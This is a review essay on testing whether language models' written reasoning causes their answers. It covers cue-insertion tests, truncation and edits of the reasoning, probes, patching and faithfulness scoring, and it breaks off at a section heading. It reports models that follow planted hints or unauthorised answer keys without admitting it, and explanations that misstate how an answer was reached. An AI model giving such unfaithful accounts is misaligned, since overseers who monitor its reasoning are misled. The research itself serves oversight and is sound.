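# Correlation or causation in language-model explanations: what behavioural tests can and cannot establish

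## What it means for reasoning to cause an answer

A large language model is a program that takes a text and continues it. When asked a question, it often writes lines or pages of working before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. It can also explain an answer afterwards if a user asks. Both kinds of text look like a record of how the model got its result, and many people use them that way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had a language model sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought by what they claimed for it. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's internal computation.

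Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer depends partly on whether the reasoning caused the answer. It did if the answer would have been different had the reasoning been different.

### How the written reasoning reaches the answer

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the process in one line. Let S₀ be the user's prompt and let M stand for a single run of the model. Then

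S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k),

where ⊕ means "append". The model takes in everything so far, produces one token, adds it to the end and starts again. Nothing else carries over from one round to the next. (Real systems store some intermediate numbers to save time, but they could rebuild them exactly from the tokens.) So when the model comes to write its answer, its input is the prompt and the reasoning together.

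Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a problem written on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and they can add one word to the board between resets. Anything they want to remember has to go on the board. But the problem stays on the board too, so if ten seconds are enough to solve it, the person can solve it from scratch in the last round and ignore the notes.

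A model's reasoning comes before its answer and forms part of the input, but Lanham, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that this order does not make the reasoning a cause of the answer. A model can produce its reasoning after the conclusion is already fixed, which they call post-hoc reasoning.

Whether written reasoning is likely to affect the answer depends on the task. One run of a model passes through a limited number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written tokens, which then serve as working memory. This argument gives good reason to expect the text to matter only on problems too hard for a single run. As Korbak and colleagues concede,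 it does not guarantee that the model uses the tokens in the way a human reader would understand them.

An explanation that comes after the answer is another matter, since the answer is on the board before the explanation begins. The explanation cannot have caused it and can at best report correctly on what did. Barez and colleagues retell an example from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined addition features with something closer to a lookup table, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had got the sum, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. Barez and colleagues list the case among failures of chain of thought, but the description came after the sum, so editing it could never have changed the sum. The only thing to test there is accuracy.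 (Such an explanation can still influence whatever the model writes next, including a second answer to the same question.)

### Different structures, same transcript

In the simplest causal structure, a chain, the prompt shapes the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. In a common-cause structure, the prompt produces the reasoning and the answer separately, and neither affects the other. Both routes can also operate at once, so that the answer depends partly on the reasoning and partly on the prompt directly.

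Suppose a prompt asks for the price of three tickets at 16 dollars each, and the model writes "3 × 16 = 48" and then answers "48". In a chain, the model copies the answer from the line it has just written. With a common cause, it multiplies 3 by 16 again from the prompt, and would do so whatever the line contained. Both produce the same transcript, so reading it can't distinguish them, but changing the line can. If an experimenter changes it to "3 × 16 = 58" and lets the model answer, the chain gives 58 and the common cause gives 48. A model with both routes could give either answer, or give 48 with less confidence than before.

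Levy and colleagues make the same point with a program that prints the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, computing each from the ones before it. The program needs the earlier numbers to compute 42, but the list does not show how it computed any of them, and quite different programs could print the same list.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, developed a procedure for identifying these structures. They first held the instruction fixed and corrupted the reasoning, putting random digits into arithmetic and negating the last third of the assertions in logic problems. Where a dataset supplied correct reasoning, they also substituted it for the model's own. Then they held the reasoning fixed and altered the instruction, either by rewording it or by adding a sentence that suggested a wrong answer. If accuracy changed significantly (p <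 0.01), they drew an arrow to the answer from the part they had changed, which gives four types of structure depending on whether each of the two arrows is present.

| Type | Does altering the instruction change the answer? | Does altering the reasoning change the answer? | Model–task pairs, of 24 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, causal chain | No | Yes | 4 | GPT-3.5 on school maths word problems (GSM8K) |
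| II, common cause | Yes | No | 5 | GPT-3.5 on addition |
| III, full connection | Yes | Yes | 10 | GPT-3.5 on multiplication |
| IV, isolation | No | No | 5 | GPT-4 on logic questions (LogiQA) |

On the word problems, corrupted reasoning cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 74% to 2%, while the misleading sentence left it at 75%. On addition, corrupted reasoning lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76%, while the misleading sentence lowered it to 23%. GPT-4 also fit the common-cause pattern on addition, and its own errors supported this. Bao and colleagues found that its working and its answer disagreed in 74% of cases, typically because it gave a correct sum after faulty steps, which could not have produced that sum alone.

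However, the tests support weaker conclusions than these labels suggest. "Instruction" here means the wording around the question, since the question itself never changed. A "chain" verdict therefore shows that a reworded or misleading instruction had no detectable effect once the reasoning was in place, but the model may still have drawn on the question directly. A "no" means that accuracy did not change significantly, which depends on the number of questions as well as on the model. The misleading sentence lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.5 points on FOLIO, a set of 204 logic problems, and this was not counted as an effect, although a smaller drop of 1.7 points on the 600 problems from ProofWriter was.

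The verdicts are also not very stable. The 2024 paper classifies GPT-4 on GSM8K as a causal chain. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same team, classifies it as isolation, with corrupted reasoning lowering its score by only 1.4 points. The follow-up also covers reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. These showed the chain type in 63% of model–task pairs, compared with 30% for ordinary models. That difference is probably real, given its size, but I-to-IV labels on single tasks deserve little weight.

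One result in the follow-up shows that the measured effect of reasoning depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long stretch of "thinking" and then a separate set of reasoning steps. On multiplication, random thinking left its accuracy at 99%, while random steps cut it to 65%. The thinking may still have contributed to the answers by shaping the steps, because Fu and colleagues kept the steps intact when they scrambled the thinking.

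### Three claims

"The reasoning caused the answer" can mean several things, and people conflate them. The prompt claim is that some factor in the prompt changed the answer. The text claim is that the reasoning text changed the answer. The content claim is that the model used the content of a stated step in the way the step describes.

In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, which Barez and colleagues also describe, the three claims do not all hold. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8 and the result came to 4. Internal analysis indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. The prompt claim therefore holds, because the hint caused the answer. The transcript does not rule out the text claim, since the model might have reached a different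 answer if the text had said 0.5 instead of 0.8. The content claim fails either way, because the text presents 0.8 as a calculated value that leads to 4, whereas the model worked back from 4 to 0.8.

The prompt claim is usually the easiest to test, but it is the least informative about the reasoning, because a hint can change an answer with or without acting through the text. The text claim is closer to what most people want to know, but it too can be true when the content claim is false. For example, a second Catalan program from Levy and colleagues prints 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step it subtracts 10 from its inputs, does the calculation and adds 10 to the result, and at the end it subtracts 10 and reports 42. Changing any of the earlier numbers may well change the final answer, yet a reader who took the numbers at face value would be wrong about every one of them. Nobody has shown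 that language models routinely use English in this way, and Korbak and colleagues think that training on human text makes them tend to use it much as people do. But finding that an edit to the text changes the answer does not rule out this kind of encoding.

Barez and colleagues instead propose four conditions that a faithful chain of thought should meet. Causal relevance means that a step matters to the conclusion, so negating it should change the answer. Causal dependence means that the conclusion rests on the stated reasons and not on an ulterior one. These two correspond roughly to the text and content claims. Completeness, the disclosure of every critical factor, is a further demand, since a model can use a step exactly as stated while also relying on a hint it doesn't mention. Soundness, meaning correct reasoning by ordinary standards, is better left out, because if a model makes a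 mistake in its working and follows it to a wrong answer, the working is still an accurate account of how it reached that answer. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required, but they also call all four conditions jointly necessary.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions of faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to assess a prisoner's risk of reoffending.

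Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility, a point evaluators still overlook. People who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Even if an explanation improves users' performance, that doesn't show it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to the model, but instead highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

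They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and particular inputs. Faithfulness cannot be measured directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

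### Observation and intervention, outside the model and inside

Observing means recording what happens together, while intervening means setting one thing to a chosen value and seeing what else changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where h is some internal state of a model and y is its output. Observation can show that p(y | h) differs from p(y), which means that knowing h helps to predict y. Intervention concerns p(y | do(h)), the distribution of outputs when the researcher sets h. Knowing h can help to predict y even if h has no effect on y, because an earlier state inside the model may be a common cause of both. Joshi and colleagues add a stronger kind of question, which is whether the output in a single case would have been different if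 h had been different. An average effect over 500 prompts does not show whether this is true for any one of them.

Behavioural and mechanistic tests can each be observational or interventional. Behavioural tests use only the model's input and output text, while mechanistic tests measure or change its activations, the numbers it computes internally at each token and layer.

| | Behavioural | Mechanistic |
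|---|---|---|
| Observation | Judging a transcript: a reader decides what the reasoning supports | Reading activations with a probe: a simple classifier predicts something from the internal numbers |
| Intervention | Editing a transcript: the researcher alters a step and the model continues from there | Patching activations: the researcher copies internal numbers from one run into another |

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed both the models' text and their activations. They gave a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, partial chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS and asked it to name the answer reached so far, if any. They also trained probes to predict the final answer from activations over the same stretches of text. On exam questions that mostly call for recall, the probes could identify the final answer much earlier than Gemini could. On graduate-level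 science questions, the two improved at more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. The probes evidently had access to information that Gemini lacked, but neither method changed anything in the models, and activations can contain information that no later computation uses. A behavioural test in the same study does support a causal reading. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the models answer immediately, the models could often give their eventual answers to the recall questions without the rest of the text.

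A probe may be picking up the text a model reads rather than anything internal to the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) fed a model's own security analyses back to it and trained probes to detect whether an analysis contained a given step. The probes scored an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.98, where AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one and 0.5 is guessing. Classifiers that saw only the written words did about as well. Li and colleagues call a step faithful only if the activations encode its content and that encoding contributes to the output.

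Editing a transcript, by contrast, is a true experiment, even though it doesn't involve looking inside the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions from Gemma-2-9B, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, 41% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. This is evidence that the written reasoning affects the answer, but Jia and Mu say it is not evidence about whether the text reflects the internal computation.

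Patching applies the same idea to the model's internal states. In the basic version, described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the researcher runs the model on a clean input and a corrupted one, copies a chosen internal state from the clean run into the corrupted run, and checks whether the original behaviour returns. If it does, that state carries something the behaviour depends on. Intervening in this way at the reasoning tokens can test whether the answer draws on them at all. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) measures the causal effect of the activations at those tokens and reports cases where a model wrote plausible reasoning but made little use of it.

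Intervening on a model's internal activations can leave it unclear whether the effect reached the answer through the written reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a probe could predict whether a model would call an external tool before the model had written any reasoning. They then steered the model by pushing its activations in the direction of a tool call. In one example, the user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model declined, while the steered model wrote reasoning in favour of setting the volume to 100 and then did so. This looks like a common cause, with an early internal decision producing both the reasoning and the action, but the steering continued while the model was writing. On one benchmark, the strongest steering towards a tool call flipped 62% of decisions when the model, Qwen3-4B,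 reasoned first and 29% when it did not, so some of the effect may well have reached the action through the text.

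## Testing whether a cue changed the answer and whether the explanation admits it

The prompt claim is that something in the prompt changed the answer. To test it, an experimenter asks a model the same question with and without a cue, which is material that points to a particular answer. If the model chooses the cued option more often when the cue is present, the cue had an effect. The experimenter then checks whether the explanations mention the cue. The first part of this test is an experiment, because the experimenter changes the cue while keeping the question the same and letting the reasoning vary, but the second part is only an observation of the text.

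### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's examples so that the correct one always came in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and explained their choice without mentioning the ordering. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

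Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of cue. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six categories of cue on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a cue and once with each cue. All six cues for a question pointed to the same wrong option, chosen at random. One cue attributed that option to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Three others placed it in a metadata tag, in the automated grader's key, or in an answer key obtained without authorisation. The sixth added no text but moved the option to position A. Young counted a cue as influential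 if the model switched to the cued option, which happened in 20% to 45% of cued runs, depending on the model.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not strongly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the newer cues were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the judge applied a broader criterion. The two figures therefore don't establish that DeepSeek-R1 became more likely to acknowledge cues.

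More recent models still omit cues from their explanations, and how often depends on where the cue appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with cues about the user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue indicated that the user was liberal or conservative. The cue appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

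Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 models stated a decision to tailor the answer less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. They also stated this decision less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The cue was worded identically in both places, so this comparison is an experiment, though the tool version also added a tool call to the transcript. Different answers may follow the cue in the two conditions, so Gema and colleagues also calculated the share of all eligible cued answers in which the model followed the preference without stating the decision. That share was higher for tool cues in every model.

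### How many of the switches did the cue cause?

An answer that switches when a cue is present may have been going to switch anyway. Suppose a model answers 1,000 items. On each one it has a 10% chance of choosing the cued option without the cue and a 35% chance with it, and every run is an independent draw. The expected results are:

| | With the cue: cued option | With the cue: another option |
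|---|---|---|
| Without the cue: cued option | 35 | 65 |
| Without the cue: another option | 315 | 585 |

The experimenter would count 315 items as influenced, but about 90 items (10% of 900) would have switched to the same option if the experimenter had run the uncued prompt a second time. The average effect is secure, because the cued option rose from 100 answers to 350, but the experimenter cannot tell from the data which individual answers the cue caused. If the cue only ever pushes towards the option it names, it made the difference in about 225 of the 315 cases, but there is no way to distinguish those from the other 90.

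This also distorts the admission rate. A model whose explanations mentioned the cue exactly when it made the difference would score 225 out of 315, or 71%, and the remaining 29% would look like concealment. With a weaker cue that raised the chance from 10% to only 15%, equally accurate explanations would score 33%.

Young's data include only one uncued run per question, so they don't measure background switching directly, but they do allow a rough estimate of its upper limit. The cue that only moved an option to position A produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If that move did not make models less likely to choose the option, background switching to it cannot have been much more common than this. Up to 29% of the 650 switches under the earlier-conversation cue could therefore be background, compared with about 6% of the 3,232 under the unauthorised answer key. Even 29% would not explain all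 the missing acknowledgements under the earlier-conversation cue, because the judge found no acknowledgement in 64.5% of those switches.

Running the uncued prompt many times gives a better estimate, for each item, of how often the model gives the cued answer without the cue. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) includes a medical coding question on which a small model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, never produced the code R18.8 in 20 uncued runs at each of three settings. When the user suggested R18.8, the model's reasoning kept returning to that guess and settling on it. If the uncued chance at a given setting were above 14%, 20 misses in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the cue caused the answer.

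Even when the model always chooses its most likely token, as in Young's tests, almost any added sentence might change the answer if two options are nearly tied. Rerunning the same prompt would not reveal this, because it would usually give the same answer. A better control is to add a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place as the cue.

It also helps to confirm that a cue affects models' answers before comparing how often they admit to it. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), some models showed no shift towards the hinted answer, and the rest relied on hints to very different degrees. The researchers fine-tuned the models on examples containing hints to teach them to use hints. This makes the comparison possible, but the conclusion applies to models trained to exploit hints.

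Gema and colleagues accounted for stances the model might take without a cue by including a cued answer only if it took a stance and the matching uncued answer did not. Between 43% and 58% of the included answers took the user's side, depending on the condition. Since each preference has two sides, these percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers took the opposite side.

### Reversing the question instead of planting a cue

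A planted cue is artificial, and a model might treat an unexplained answer key differently from an ordinary influence. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used no planted cues. They asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", using facts such as film release dates and the locations of places. They filtered out ambiguous pairs, so exactly one of the two answers should be yes.

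Asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it also answered no, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% to the second. Neither explanation mentioned the order of the names.

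Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten responses to each question in 4,834 pairs. They flagged a pair if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points across similar questions, and it did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. They flagged 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These rates can't be compared with admission rates from cue tests, because they are shares of all pairs, while an admission rate covers only answers that a cue appears to have changed.

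Repeated sampling makes these results less likely to be due to chance than results from a single pair of runs. When the researchers collected many more responses for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of flagged pairs still qualified. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the order of the names affects some answers. It is less clear whether the reasoning is a rationalisation. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a different word order might lead the model to recall different facts and base its answer on them. In that case, the model did use the facts it stated, even though they were wrong.

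Two findings suggest rationalisation, though neither is decisive. Models sometimes stated different facts in the two versions of a question, but word order could systematically alter what they recall. Probes could also partly predict from activations, before the reasoning began, which way a model would lean, but the model may not use the information that the probes detected.

### What silence about a cue shows

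When a cue changes an answer but the explanation never mentions it, the explanation may still have carried the cue's influence. For example, a model that has read that a professor favours B might look for evidence for B, write it down and base its answer on what it wrote. The cue would then have affected the answer through the explanation. The omission is equally compatible with the cue having changed the answer without going through the explanation.

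Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, build on this point in a direct reply to Barez and colleagues. They gave three small models cues in the form of a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, or black squares marking an option. By the usual scoring, at least 80% of the explanations for switched answers were unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this scoring confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, which no written account of a large network's computation can avoid. (They also estimated, by mediation analysis, that explanations silent about the cue carried part of its effect.)

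They reasoned that if a model omits the cue only because it is being selective, then some of its other explanations for the same answer should mention it. To test this they defined faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the cue:

faithful@k = E[1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of sampled runs of a question that switched to the cued answer, c is the number of those runs whose reasoning mentions the cue, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and E is the average over questions. Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 samples per question. With the professor cue, faithful@16 came close to 0.9 for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With the metadata and black-squares cues, faithful@16 barely rose for any of the three models. Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved on all three cues, though less on metadata and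 black squares.

The rise to 0.9 is weaker evidence than it looks. If each explanation has an independent chance r of mentioning the cue, then faithful@k is about 1 − (1 − r)^k. With r at 13%, faithful@16 is 0.89. With r at 0.5%, it is 0.08, and the curve would look flat. Occasional, random mentions can therefore produce very different curves for different cues. Zaman and Srivastava treat the contrast between cues as evidence against such random mentions because they expect these to make all the curves grow similarly, but that would happen only if the cues had similar mention rates. A model that mentions the professor in only one explanation out of eight would still produce the rise to about 0.9, although someone who reads one explanation would usually not learn about the professor.

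The experiment has two other limitations. It gave the models more attempts without giving them more space, so it does not support the suggestion that tight token limits cause many of the failures to mention the cue. And the judge that decided whether an explanation mentioned the cue had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31% against human labels. Taking the best of 16 attempts magnifies false positives. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of explanations that don't mention the cue, it would find at least one "mention" among 16 of them 56% of the time.

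The incompleteness objection does not depend on faithful@k, though. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the blogger nostalgebraist makes a simpler version of it. People routinely leave out some of the many factors that influenced a decision when they explain it, so it is unclear why anyone should expect a model to list them all. The post originally said that the reasoning in Turpin and colleagues' experiment stayed roughly constant while the answers changed. nostalgebraist later withdrew that account but kept the conclusion. The correction matters because a cue test doesn't show that the cue had an effect outside the reasoning, as an experiment that held the reasoning constant would.

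Barez and colleagues defend the stricter standard, their completeness condition, by arguing that people can rely on an explanation to understand or predict a model's behaviour only if the explanation meets it. In their example, a model is asked for the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt falsely states that these add up to 32. The model works correctly up to the last step, then copies 32 from the prompt without saying so. A reader would see an arithmetic slip and have no reason to suspect the prompt.

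The two sides are closer than you would think from their titles. Barez and colleagues do not demand that an explanation match the internal computation one-to-one, and Zaman and Srivastava accept that cue tests are a useful measure of what models report. They disagree over whether leaving out a decisive factor makes an explanation unfaithful or merely incomplete. On the practical question, Barez and colleagues have the better case, because the cue is not one of countless minor influences. Experimenters select the answers that changed when they added it, and someone auditing a model for hidden influences needs to know about such a factor. But Zaman and Srivastava are right that the omission is only weak evidence about the steps the explanation does contain. Both sides could accept the finding that the explanation did not disclose the cue.

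### What counts as an admission

Even that finding depends on how the evaluator defines disclosure. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to score the 10,276 answers that the five text cues had changed in the earlier study. A search for 38 text patterns, such as references to a professor's suggestion, found acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. A pipeline that accepted every pattern match and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models found it in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the cue served as a reason for the answer, found it in 69.7%.

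The disagreement was concentrated in certain types of cue:

| Cue | Switched answers | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata tag | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader's key | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor cue, the pipeline found acknowledgement in 883 cases where Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened in only 2. In a typical disputed explanation, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and says it also arrived at B. The pipeline counts this as an admission because it mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 rejects it because the model presents its analysis as independent. The choice of scorer also changes which models rank highest. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B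 came first under the pipeline and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third.

Young considers both readings defensible, and they answer different questions. Pattern matching measures whether a monitor would learn that the cue was there, while the stricter standard measures whether the text attributes the answer to the cue. Neither scorer can establish whether an individual explanation is accurate, because that depends on whether the cue caused that switch. If it did, the model's claim to have reached B independently is false. If the model would have switched to B anyway, as in 90 of the 315 cases in the invented example, the claim may be true, in which case the stricter scorer would mark an accurate explanation as unfaithful.

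Other studies set different thresholds for counting a cue as admitted. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), the judge does not count a cue if the reasoning mentions it only at the end, to check an answer already reached on clinical grounds. Gema and colleagues require a stated decision to tailor the answer, so a passing mention of the user's politics is not enough. They also scored their transcripts with a second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, which gave every model a higher rate than the first judge had. The main comparisons between types of cue held under both judges, and in general such comparisons are more reliable than any single percentage.

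The result also depends on which text the evaluator reads. Young's first study, which used a cruder keyword search, found references to the cue in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but a model that kept its final answers short would produce the same pattern.

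### Scores that are correlational by design

Some tests change the input less than planting an answer does. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova et al., 2023) inserted words that changed the prediction and checked whether the model's explanation reflected the insertion. An explanation that repeated the entire input would always pass this test. The test also treats every changed prediction alike, however much the model's probabilities moved.

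Siegel and colleagues addressed both problems in 2024 with the correlational counterfactual test. For each edit, it measures how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers moved:

T = ½ Σ_y |p(y | edited input) − p(y | original input)|

The test then correlates T, the size of an edit's effect on the answer, with whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, across many edits. A model scores well if its explanations mention the words that affected its answers and leave out those that did not, and it gets no credit for mentioning every word. Each value of T is a causal effect, since the experimenter made the edit. The final score, however, is a correlation between those effects and the mentions, and other factors could produce it. For example, an unusual word might both shift the answer and be more likely to appear in the explanation, even if the explanation does not draw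 on whatever made the answer shift.

Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do on a different input. In Hase and Potts (2026), *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, the reader is another language model, called the simulator. It sees a question containing a cue, along with the first model's reasoning and answer, and predicts how that model would answer without the cue. A second simulator makes the same prediction without seeing the reasoning. The difference in their success shows how much the reasoning adds to the answer, which often reveals a lot by itself.

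Hase and Potts also trained models to write more predictive reasoning. When an explanation misled the simulator, they had the model rewrite it to say that the cue had influenced the answer, then trained on the rewrite. For gpt-oss-120b, this raised the simulator's score on cue questions by about 35 points. The score accounts for both missed influence and false alarms, so a model could not do well by always claiming to be influenced. On more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance, the gain was only 2 points. The improvement also did not carry over to cues against an option. This suggests that the models mainly learned to report one kind of influence, rather than to explain themselves better in general.

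Simulatability is useful because people often read explanations to predict what a model will do next. But a model can score highly even if its reasoning didn't affect the answer. An explanation written after the answer could predict the model's behaviour perfectly, and so could reasoning produced alongside an answer that was already fixed. To find out whether the answer depended on the reasoning, an experimenter has to change the reasoning itself.

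## Testing whether edits to the written reasoning change the answer

To test whether the reasoning text changed the answer, an experimenter keeps the question fixed, alters the reasoning and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Lanham and colleagues did this in four ways in 2023, and most later tests are variations on theirs.

### The four original edits

Lanham and colleagues used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, averaging four sentences each. Each edit targeted one way the reasoning might be unfaithful.

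| Edit | Possibility under test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer | The model had already settled on its answer | Reasoning changed the answer over 60% of the time on algebra problems (AQuA), but under 10% on three sets of school science questions |
| Put a mistake in one sentence and let the model rewrite the rest | The same | Nearly the same ranking of tasks |
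| Paraphrase the opening sentences and let the model continue | The wording carries hidden information | Accuracy barely changed on almost all tasks |
| Replace the reasoning with rows of dots | Extra computation improves the answers, whatever the text contains | The dots did not raise accuracy |

In one mistake test, the question said that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly answered 7.2%. A second model then changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning. Continuing from the edited reasoning, the first model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. The edit apparently changed the answer, though the new answer doesn't follow from the edited step.

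Inserted mistakes had a larger measured effect than truncation on all eight tasks. This suggests that a wrong step can affect the answer more than a missing one, but some of the difference may come from resampling the rest of the reasoning, which may change the answer even without a mistake. Resampling from the same point with the original sentence in place would control for this.

The filler result shows only that extra tokens alone did not help this model on these tasks. The model could still have done unstated computation while writing meaningful text. Long rows of dots are unlike ordinary training text, which may be why accuracy fell slightly on some tasks.

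How much the answers depended on the reasoning also had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on the reasoning more than they did in any other task except AQuA.

### Truncation as a drop in log probability

Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts in the model's confidence. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, express the truncation test as a drop in log probability:

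s_i = log p(a | q, r₁, …, r_n) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, r_{i−1})

Here q is the question, r₁ to r_n are the reasoning steps and a is the model's original answer. The score for step i compares the full reasoning with the reasoning cut off just before step i.

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.96 after four steps, but only 0.24 when the experimenter keeps just the first two. Then s₃ = ln 0.96 − ln 0.24 = 1.39, so the answer is a quarter as likely. This score measures the joint effect of removing steps 3 and 4, so it doesn't show that step 3 matters by itself. If the probability had fallen only to 0.71, the model would still have preferred the same answer, but the score would have been 0.30.

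Swaroop and colleagues compared truncation with two edits that replaced a single step with an irrelevant fact. In one, the model rewrote everything after the replacement. In the other, the original later steps stayed in place. For a version of Qwen3-8B on school maths word problems, the average drop was 3.47 with truncation, 0.58 with rewriting and 0.43 with the later steps fixed. Truncation removes the later steps, whereas after a replacement the model can work out the missing result again or read it from a later line. A score therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports what happened to the rest of the text.

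### Truncating the reasoning of newer models

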